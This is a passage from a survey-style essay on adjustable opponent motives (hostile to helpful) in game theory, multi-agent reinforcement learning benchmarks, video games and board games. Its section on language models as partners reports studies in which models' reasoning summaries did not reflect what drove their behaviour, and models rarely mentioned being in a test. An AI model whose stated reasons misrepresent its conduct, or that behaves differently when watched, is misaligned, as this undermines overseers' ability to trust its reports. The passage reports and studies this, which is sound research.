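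The network takes the weights as input at every step, so a designer can change them during an episode. But the weights stayed constant within each training episode, so the network estimates values as if the current weights will last until the end. A predator set to hunt alone will not stay near its partner in case the designer switches it to teamwork. *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2019) studies changing weights as a problem in its own right, with agents that learn to handle new weights as they come up rather than training on a whole range in advance.

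### Compromises that no weight selects

Adding up weighted rewards also rules out some kinds of behaviour. Suppose an opponent can take three items for itself, leave three for the player, or share inefficiently, so that each gets one. Under formula A, these options are worth 3, 3λ and 1 + λ. No value of λ makes sharing the best option. A designer could alternate between the two extremes from game to game, but in each game one agent would get nothing.

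In *Evaluating Tunable Agents with Non-Linear Utility Functions under Expected Scalarised Returns*, Malerba and Mannion (2021) tried rewards that can express such wishes. In one version, items of a colour count only up to a limit, so the agent has a reason to move on to something else. Medium-sized networks trained this way reached about 25 different outcomes that they could not improve in one respect without losing in another, compared with 17 for ordinary weights. But when an episode ended in one of the best outcomes that any agent had found, it was the right one for the current preferences only 39% of the time, compared with 62% for ordinary weights.

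### Estimating β from the opponent's moves

Grau-Moya and colleagues estimate the opponent's β by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed moves most probable. Under the logit rule, the estimate rises if the opponent's moves were better for the player than the current estimate predicted, and falls if they were worse.

In heads or tails, suppose the player always picks heads and the opponent matches in 15 of 20 rounds. The logit rule gives odds of exp(2β) to 1 for heads, and the observed odds are 3 to 1, so the estimate is β = ln(3)/2, or about 0.55. With only 20 rounds, the usual 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.04 to 1.06.

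Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the method on their grid game with opponents whose true β was 5 or −10. The estimates settled on the right value for both opponents from three different starting guesses, even though the player was still learning the game. This was an easy test, because the opponents followed exactly the formula that the player was fitting. For any other opponent, as the researchers acknowledge, the estimate settles on whichever β best matches its policy. The method would fail in heads or tails because of the flaw in the paper's formulas, which make the opponent toss a fair coin at every β, so its moves give no information about β.

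The paper also bounds the regret, which is how much worse the player's running estimates predict the opponent than the best estimates chosen with hindsight. Against an opponent with a fixed β, the total regret after R rounds grows at most in proportion to √R. The average per round therefore shrinks like 1/√R, and a hundred times as many rounds make the bound ten times smaller. Against a changing opponent, the bound is proportional to

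√R · (1 + sum of squared changes in the best β from round to round)

If the changes in the best β soon die out, the average still shrinks to zero. But if the best β moves by 1 every round, the changes sum to about R and the bound grows faster than the number of rounds, so it guarantees nothing. The fixed-opponent result guarantees good predictions, but not a correct β, because two values of β can predict the same moves equally well. Grau-Moya and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that it guarantees a correct β.

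To balance a game, they set the player's own parameter from the estimate:

β_P = |β_O| + Δ

The program is the player, and the human customer would be the opponent. Δ sets how much stronger the program should be than the customer. In Pong, a player with a fixed β_P of 50 easily beat an opponent with β_O = −20. When the player instead estimated β_O during play and kept its own parameter close to the magnitude of that estimate, its average reward fell to about 0, an even match. Other values of Δ gave different margins.

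The rule works in Pong because the two sides have the same task, so equal parameters mean roughly equal strength. It also discards the sign, so the program responds to a helper at 20 exactly as it does to an adversary at −20. A negative Δ is meant to let a weak customer win, but it can make the program try to lose. With β_O = −3 and Δ = −5, for example, the program's own β is −2.

### Detecting cooperation in games and traffic

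A player can also respond to an opponent's attitude without estimating β or λ. In *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) trained a cooperative policy and a defecting one. They made intermediate policies by taking weighted averages of the two policies' action probabilities, so a cooperation degree of 0.7 gives the cooperative policy 70% of the weight. They trained another network to estimate how cooperative the opponent was from a sequence of game images. During play, the player uses this estimate to choose a policy that is equally or slightly more cooperative.

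Wang and colleagues used two games. In Apple-Pear, each agent prefers a different fruit. In Fruit Gathering, agents collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other for a while. When two agents used the method in Apple-Pear, they reached full cooperation even when both started by defecting. Against an opponent that switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting, a player using the method earned more than if it had always cooperated, and the pair earned more than if the player had always defected.

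Detection got worse when the opponent switched quickly. In Fruit Gathering, the network takes the last 50 images as input, and the player moves its estimate only 2% of the way to each new reading. The old estimate still has about half its weight 34 steps after a switch, and the window also takes time to fill with new behaviour. Faster updating would make the player respond sooner to switches, but also to more false alarms.

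The scale is again narrower than it looks, because even the "defecting" policy in Apple-Pear was mildly friendly. Wang and colleagues trained it on a reward that weighted the agent's own fruit three times as heavily as the other agent's, which is equivalent to λ = 1/3.

Outside games, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) estimated people's attitudes from how they drive. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, they used formula C, with the angle θ as each driver's social value orientation. They learned what drivers value, such as progress and comfort, from recordings of a Los Angeles highway. Their program predicts the path a driver would take at each candidate angle, given that the other car is also responding. The most likely angle is the one whose predicted path is closest to the real one.

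They tested the predictions on 92 merges from the recordings:

| Model of the other driver | Prediction error, relative to no interaction |
|---|---|
| Ignores the interaction | 1.00 |
| Selfish (θ = 0°) | 0.95 |
| Best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| Angle estimated continuously | 0.75 |

So most of the improvement came from the angle, not from modelling the interaction as a game. But an angle that can change from moment to moment may also compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. In one merge, a driver appeared selfish, then prosocial while letting the other car in, then selfish again. A driver with a constant, moderate angle might have behaved the same way, because making room requires less sacrifice at some moments than at others.

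Schwarting and colleagues also simulated a merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, close to pure altruism. The estimate of this angle was vague and inaccurate while the cars were far apart, because altruists and egoists drive alike when no other cars are nearby. It quickly approached 80° during the merge, then drifted away afterwards.

### When different motives produce the same moves

A weak helper and a weak adversary are hard to tell apart because both look almost random. If the player always picks heads, an opponent with β = 0.1 picks heads 55% of the time, and one with β = −0.1 picks it 45% of the time. It typically takes about 150 rounds before the opponent's moves are 20 times as likely under the correct sign as under the wrong one. At β = 1 and −1 it takes two rounds, and at 0.01 and −0.01 about 15,000.

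A player that tosses a fair coin is safe from a hostile opponent but can't find out whether the opponent is hostile, because an opponent that knows about the coin has no reason to favour either side. To learn more, the player has to become predictable for a while, which lowers its score by 0.76 points per round if β is −1.

A skilled selfish opponent causes a different error. Suppose the opponent gets half a point for picking heads, doesn't care about the player, and picks heads 90% of the time. A player that knows nothing of the prize and fits only β gets an answer that depends on its own habits:

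| Player's choices | Opponent picks heads | Fitted β | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 90% | 1.1 | helpful |
| Always tails | 90% | −1.1 | hostile |
| A long run of heads, then an equal run of tails | 90% | 0 | random |

More data from the same habit only makes the player more confident in the wrong answer. In the last row, at least, the player can tell that the fitted model is missing something by checking it against the observed frequencies. An opponent with β = 0 would pick heads half the time, and this one picks it far more often.

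The player can then fit a model with both skill κ and regard λ. The logarithm of the opponent's odds of picking heads is κ(0.5 + 2λ) when the player always picks heads and κ(0.5 − 2λ) when the player always picks tails. The opponent picks heads 90% of the time in both cases, so both expressions equal about 2.2, which correctly gives λ = 0 and κ = 4.4. A player that knows there is a prize but not its size can still infer the sign of λ, but not its magnitude, from the difference between the two frequencies.

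Some actions fit several motives. In Fruit Gathering, firing the beam at a rival leaves more apples for the shooter, so both a selfish agent and a spiteful one have reason to do it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an opponent that defects against a defector could have any λ below 1/4. To tell selfishness from spite, the player needs to see a choice in which harming the player would also lower the opponent's own score. For instance, an opponent that can give up one point to reduce the player's score by three will do so only if λ is below −1/3.

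Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, designed an experiment with people to address this difficulty. One person chose between two allocations for themselves and a passive partner, who could not retaliate. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which gives 625 possible choices and many trade-offs between helping the other, getting ahead and reducing inequality. But in the common experiment where someone divides a fixed sum, making a selfish-looking split more generous also makes it more equal, so generosity looks the same as a dislike of inequality.

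Participants also predicted each other's choices. The model that best matched their predictions starts with a range of possible preferences and, after each choice, gives more weight to those that made that choice likely. It outperformed over 15,000 models that sort people into types, such as altruists and competitors. Most people gave a stranger's payoff positive weight but gave their own about nine times as much, which corresponds to a λ of roughly 0.11 if one ignores their feelings about inequality. Participants' first guesses about others were partly wrong, because they expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead, and the choices showed the opposite.

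### Opponents that imitate another setting

All these methods assume that the opponent is not trying to influence the estimate. Suppose two agents play the same prisoner's dilemma ten times, and the player cooperates until the opponent defects. A selfish opponent that always defects earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. If it cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, it earns 32, more than the 30 that a sincere cooperator gets. During those nine rounds, the player cannot distinguish the selfish opponent from a sincere cooperator.

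A selfish firm in the quantity game can also raise its profit by seeming hostile. It can do this by producing as much as a firm with λ = −1, provided the player expects this to continue and cuts its own output. Under the balancing rule, an expert at Pong could play carelessly for a while to bring the estimate of β_O close to zero, and then win easily. This is harmless in a game meant for fun but would matter in a tournament.

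An opponent can most easily imitate a cooperative one when the payoffs are small, so its cooperation then shows little about what it will do when it can gain a lot by defecting. Estimates from low-stakes play are therefore less reliable when the stakes rise.

### Language models as partners

If the partner is a language model, a player could ask about its motives or read its reasoning. In *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of language models in mixed-motive games, a grader reads the reason a model gives for each decision and assigns a label for the main intent, such as prosocial, self-interested, punishing or deceptive. These labels can help distinguish different motives behind identical moves, but only if the model's explanations are accurate.

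*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) compared models' reasoning with what actually changed their behaviour. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning was visible, the two mostly agreed. For example, when the model cooperated more because its actions were public, most of the change came from responses that mentioned reputation. For Fable 5.1, only summaries of the reasoning were available, and in some settings they did not reflect the changes in behaviour. The models often did not mention being in a test, even when the prompt told them they were. A player therefore can't assume that a partner that never mentions a test is behaving as it would outside one.

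A player can also be misled by relying on moves alone. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise strategies such as always defecting or always cooperating. The agent that came first in the prompt usually followed the strategy of always defecting, while the second more often cooperated or responded to the other's moves. A player that met the model in only one position would get a poor idea of how it behaves in the other.

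*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses separate parameters for an agent's motives and its skill. The motive parameters are weights on its own payoff, others' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The skill parameters describe errors, such as looking only one step ahead, repeating the last action or choosing at random. Without the error parameters, a language model that fails to plan ahead could look selfish when it has only overlooked the later benefits of cooperating.

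Abels and colleagues prompted language models with 24 different sets of priorities and fitted this model to their choices in three games about shared resources and public goods. Allowing for errors improved predictions of choices left out of the fitting, and a model fitted to one game also helped predict play in the others. Preferences measured with 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not predict play consistently, much as Saponara and colleagues found in the Centipede Game. These results suggest that a player trying to predict how a language model will treat it would learn more from watching the model play a different game than from giving it a questionnaire.

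## How game generators, research environments and commercial games vary cooperation

Few existing tools have a setting that adjusts an opponent from hostile to helpful. Most vary something related, such as random payoffs, players' goals, the choice of partners, the supply of ammunition or the roles in a deck of cards. Only some of these settings can make an opponent hostile, and researchers have rarely measured behaviour across the whole range of any of them.

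### Random games with a chosen correlation

GAMUT is a program that generates games for testing algorithms. In *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues identified 122 kinds of game that earlier researchers had found interesting. A payoff table filled with independent random numbers has zero probability of being any of these kinds, so the team wrote 35 generators that cover 71 of them.

One of GAMUT's generators makes covariant games. The user chooses a correlation ρ, and GAMUT draws the payoffs for each outcome from a normal distribution in which any two agents' payoffs have that correlation. In a large game, the payoff correlation Γ is close to ρ. A two-agent game is common-payoff at ρ = 1 and zero-sum at ρ = −1.

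With two agents, a designer can get the same kind of game by taking two unrelated random numbers, x and y, for each outcome and setting

u_P = x and u_O = ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·y

This is formula C with sin θ = ρ, so a covariant game is equivalent to a random base game with only the opponent adjusted. A ρ of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 30°, and −0.5 to −30°. But GAMUT draws new random numbers for every game, so a game at 0.5 and a game at −0.5 differ in everything else too. To isolate the effect of motive, an experimenter could keep x and y the same and change only ρ.

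Larger groups can't reach −1. If every payoff has a variance of 1, the variance of the n agents' total is

n + n(n − 1)ρ

The variance of the total payoff can't be negative, so ρ can't go below −1/(n − 1). Three agents can't all be complete opposites, because if the first agent's payoff always moves against the second's and the third's, then the second's and third's move together. At the limit, the total payoff never varies, which makes the game zero-sum for any number of agents. With ten agents, the limit is about −0.11, so any two agents have almost unrelated payoffs even though the group is in pure conflict.

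The model comes from Rinott and Scarsini, in *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games*. They studied how many equilibria a random game has in which nobody randomises. As the game grows, this number tends to zero if ρ is negative and rises without limit if ρ is positive. For two agents, the averages at three values of ρ are easy to calculate exactly:

| Actions per agent | ρ = −1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 |
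|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1 | 5.26 |

In a large game, a fully hostile opponent almost always forces both agents to randomise, while a fully friendly one leaves them with several equilibria to choose from.

*Generating games with GAMUT*, a tutorial for the game theory package PyGambit, illustrates this with two games that have three actions per agent. At ρ = 0.8, the solver found an equilibrium in which both agents always take their first action. At ρ = −0.5, it found one in which both randomise, with the first agent choosing its second action 37% of the time and its third 63%. This contrast agrees with the theory, though one game per setting is weak evidence. QuantEcon's *Game Generators* offers the same kind of game with the same limits on ρ. The random games of Mimun and colleagues, in which the opponent's payoff sometimes copies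 the player's, cover only the cooperative half of the range.

Nudelman and colleagues didn't use the full range in their tests. They tested equilibrium-finding programs on games with ρ at 0.9, at 0 and at random values, but tested learning algorithms only at random values. Three learning algorithms played each other in 100 covariant games with two actions per agent, for 100,000 rounds at a time. They averaged the results across all values of ρ, so we can't tell from the average whether an algorithm did better when interests agreed. Galla and Farmer's experiments, which varied Γ deliberately, are more informative about that.

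### Competitiveness scores in XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world from DeepMind that builds its games out of goals. Each goal joins simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow pyramid, with "and", "or" and "not". A player earns 1 at every moment when its goal holds and 0 otherwise. It sees its own goal but not the other players'.

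A game's competitiveness is calculated from every combination of true and false conditions in which at least one player earns a reward. It is the share of those combinations in which some players earn a reward and others don't. A game in which two players have the same goal scores 0, and hide and seek scores 1.

Suppose one player wants to hold a yellow sphere and the other wants to be near a yellow pyramid. Each goal can be met whether or not the other is, so there are four combinations. At least one player earns a reward in three of them, and exactly one does in two of those three, so the game scores 2/3.

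These two goals are unrelated, yet the score is well above the middle of the scale. The score also depends on how hard the goals are. If each player has three conditions of its own, the game scores 0.22 when meeting any one is enough and 0.93 when all three must be met at once, even though the payoffs are uncorrelated in both cases. Two games that score 1 can also differ in how opposed they are. Hide and seek has a Γ of −1, because one player earns a reward exactly when the other doesn't. In Capture the Cube, each player wants a cube on its own floor and not on the other's. If all four combinations count equally, neither player earns a reward in half of them, and Γ is only −1/3.

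No point on the competitiveness scale therefore marks indifference, and a high score can mean either that the players oppose each other or that rewards are rare. But the goals are easy to tune. Stooke and colleagues proved that a small edit to one player's goal changes the score only slightly, unless rewards are very rare, and they checked this on 1,000 edited versions of a game. A designer could use such edits to change only the opponent.

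XLand is also one of the few environments tested across its whole range of competitiveness. Stooke and colleagues spread their test games evenly over that range and paired each game and map with seven different partners, making 11,746 tasks. Relative to the best results of other trained agents, their final agent did better on the more competitive games. But the partners included one that never moved and one that acted at random. Even hide and seek involves no real opposition with such a partner, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agent copes with a determined opponent.

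In a smaller test using a version of Chicken, Stooke and colleagues saved an agent at 13 points in training and played every pairing in 1,000 worlds. Later versions of the agent cooperated more with copies of themselves but dominated the earliest versions more. Training had changed how the agent treated a partner, although the goals in the game stayed the same.

### Changing the partners in Melting Pot

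Melting Pot, also from DeepMind, keeps a game's payoffs fixed and changes who plays it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) defines a test scenario as a "substrate" (the map and rules) plus a "background population" of ready-made partners. Agents can train on the substrate without limit but meet these partners only in the test. The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded this to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

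Designers decide how a partner should behave, train it on whatever reward produces that behaviour, even if it differs from the game's reward, and then check it in 10 to 30 episodes. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, for example, Leibo and colleagues trained specialists in each of the three moves. In Cleanup, they combined simpler behaviours to make a partner that cleans the river only if others do. Such a partner is more realistic than an agent with a fixed λ, but it has no number that a designer could raise or lower.

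Leibo and colleagues varied how much the agents they were testing valued others' rewards. Selfish agents maximised their own reward (λ = 0), while prosocial agents maximised the group's average (λ = 1). The prosocial agents did worse overall. In Stag Hunt, two of the three prosocial types scored about as well as their selfish counterparts during training but did much worse with strangers. They had learned only to cooperate, and partners who defected exploited them. In Cleanup, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

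The ready-made partners usually received higher rewards alongside prosocial agents. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry games, which the prosocial agents had not learned well enough to help their partners. Leibo and colleagues trained no hostile agents, and they left prosocial agents out of zero-sum games because the group's average reward there is always zero.

### Newer environments

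Businesses that cooperate and compete at the same time practise what management researchers call coopetition. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, turned this idea into 20 environments in which each agent repeatedly decides how much to contribute. An agent's reward can include the others' payoffs:

own payoff + Σ D × (another agent's payoff)

The weight D, between 0 and 1, can differ for every pair of agents and in each direction. This is formula A without negative weights. In a model of Samsung and Sony's joint venture in LCD screens, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff and Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's. Pant and Yu derived these numbers from how much each firm depended on the other, and Sony needed Samsung's factories more than Samsung needed Sony. But dependence doesn't imply goodwill, since a firm may depend heavily on a supplier and still welcome a fall in the supplier's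 profits, as long as the parts keep arriving.

Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms under three kinds of reward: each agent's own payoff, the weighted sum above, and the average of all payoffs. Some algorithms train each agent separately, while others share information between agents during training. In 11 of the 20 environments, switching from agents' own payoffs to the weighted sum changed which of these two approaches did better. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which approach did better under each reward, so the direction of the change is unclear.

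One of Pant and Yu's follow-up tests suggests that an algorithm's instability can be mistaken for an effect of regard for others. In their main study, three related algorithms broke down in a model of the Apache software community when rewards included other agents' payoffs, but mostly trained normally on selfish rewards. Pant and Yu then did 135 shorter runs, covering all three kinds of reward and three learning rates, and every run failed at the same step. They concluded that the algorithms were unstable under any of the rewards, and that some selfish runs in the main study had avoided failure only because the longer runs began updating later.

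Environments for language models more often set motives through instructions. In a negotiation game that Abdelnabi and co-authors introduced in 2024, six parties bargain over five issues in building a sports complex. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) describes three attitudes a prompt can give an agent. A cooperative agent puts reaching a deal first, a greedy one maximises its own score, and an adversarial one tries to prevent a deal.

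These attitudes resemble positive, zero and negative values of λ, but the effect of each depends on the agent's role. According to *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025), a deal needs the agreement of at least five of the six parties, including two particular ones. An adversarial agent can therefore block every deal if it plays one of those two, but can be outvoted if it plays any of the other four. The study also found that models with 8 billion parameters or fewer couldn't follow the game's format, which an experimenter might mistake for unwillingness to cooperate.

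*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu et al., 2026) does not set its agents' attitudes toward each other. Its language-model agents play a game of conquest in which the first player to achieve its own secret objective wins. Players can negotiate in private, but their deals are not binding, so alliances form and break as the players' interests change. People accepted 56.3% of offers without a counteroffer, compared with 67.6% for the models, and were less reliable partners. Prompts based on these differences raised the models' win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%. Even a completely selfish agent would cooperate as a tactic in this game, so it is a good test of judgement but a poor way to control motive.

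*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) also doesn't vary the agents' motives. It compares prisoner's dilemma tournaments that have repeated meetings, competing groups, or both. The survey *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a parameter for the balance between self-interest and collaboration, but as part of a general model. Among environments for language models, Liao and colleagues' bargaining game is still the closest to a signed λ, although they used only three values.

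### Difficulty and pacing in video games

Commercial video games usually adjust the opposition's strength but not its motive. Designers call this dynamic difficulty adjustment. *The Case for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* (Hunicke, 2005) describes Hamlet, a system for the shooting game *Half-Life* that tracks the damage a player takes and estimates whether the player is about to run out of health. If so, it can intervene, for instance by supplying more health. The balancing rule of Grau-Moya and colleagues has a similar purpose but works by changing how well the program plays.

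Weakening an enemy and changing its motive can have the same effect on a player's score, but they call for different tactics. A player survives longer when an enemy's shots do half as much damage but should still take cover, whereas if the enemy becomes an ally, the player should come out and work with it. A player who has met only weakened enemies has had no practice at recognising an ally.

In *Left 4 Dead* (2008), four players fight through crowds of zombies, and a program called the Director controls when the zombies attack. Michael Booth, one of the game's designers, explained it in a 2009 talk, *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*. The Director estimates each player's stress, which rises when the player is hurt or kills a zombie at close range and falls during quiet periods. It sends zombies until stress peaks, continues for a few seconds, and then holds back new attacks until the players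 have rested. Booth described this as adjusting the game's pacing rather than its difficulty.

The Director comes closest in these games to an opponent whose attitude changes during play, since it alternates between putting pressure on the players and relieving it, though the zombies themselves are always hostile. But the Director responds to the players' stress and places no fixed value on their success.

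### Secret roles in board games

Some board games change players' motives by dealing loyalty cards. In *Shadows over Camelot* (2005), the players are knights who win or lose together, except that one may be a traitor who wins if the others lose. Each player secretly gets one of eight loyalty cards, one of which is the traitor's. With five players, there is a traitor in 5/8 of games. A loyal player knows that the traitor's card is among the other seven, so each of the other four players has a 1/7 chance of holding it.

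If a loyal knight has a λ of 1 and a traitor a λ of −1, the average λ for any one of the others is 6/7 − 1/7, or about 0.71, but no player actually has that value. An opponent with a λ of 0.71 would help whenever its own loss was small enough. The traitor may help for most of the game to avoid suspicion and then do as much damage as possible at the end. The loyal players therefore have to work out who the traitor is, which they would not need to do if the others had a known, moderate λ. *Battlestar Galactica* (2008) makes this harder by dealing a second round of loyalty cards halfway through, so a player who has been helping sincerely may change sides. *Melting Pot 2.0* includes Hidden Agenda, a game of this type for trained agents.

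Semi-cooperative games give everyone mixed motives. In *Dead of Winter* (2014), most players win only if the group achieves its main objective and they achieve their own secret objective. A player whose secret objective is out of reach cannot win even if the group succeeds. At λ = 0 such a player is indifferent to the others' result, at 0.01 it still helps them win, and at −0.01 it tries to make them lose too. The rules don't specify which it should do, so the result can depend on a tiny amount of goodwill or ill will.

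### The frameworks compared

| Framework | What varies | Can it be negative? | Continuous? | Can it change the opponent alone? | Behaviour measured across the range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMUT's covariant games | correlation between payoffs | yes | yes | yes, with two agents and the same random numbers | only partly; most settings pooled |
| XLand | goals, scored for competitiveness | no, 0 to 1 | in small steps | yes | yes, but some partners ignored their goals |
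| Melting Pot | partners | some are hostile, but there is no scale | no | yes | by scenario |
| Coopetition-Gym | weight on others' payoffs | no, 0 to 1 | yes | yes | three kinds of reward |
| Six-party negotiation | attitude in the prompt | yes | no, three attitudes | yes | by attitude |
| Cooperate to Compete | secret objectives | no scale | no | no | no |
| Hamlet | health and other supplies | motive doesn't change | yes | no, it changes the player's resources | no |
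| *Left 4 Dead* | timing of attacks | motive doesn't change | no, in phases | yes | no |
| Traitor games | secret roles | yes | no | yes | no |

Only GAMUT's covariant games have a continuous setting that can be positive or negative, and it measures the opponent's motive only when there are two agents. The negotiation prompts and the traitor's card also change what the opponent wants, but in a few large steps. Hamlet and the Director can make a game feel more or less friendly without changing the opponent's motive.

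Coopetition-Gym would be the easiest of the research environments to extend, because its reward formula also works with negative weights. The range of weights would have to depend on group size, because with six agents, a weight of −0.2 on each of the others already makes the game zero-sum. Melting Pot would need new partners, each trained on its own reward plus λ times the tested agent's, at several values of λ. Developers could then measure how an agent treats unfamiliar partners at each value of λ, including values it had never met in training.
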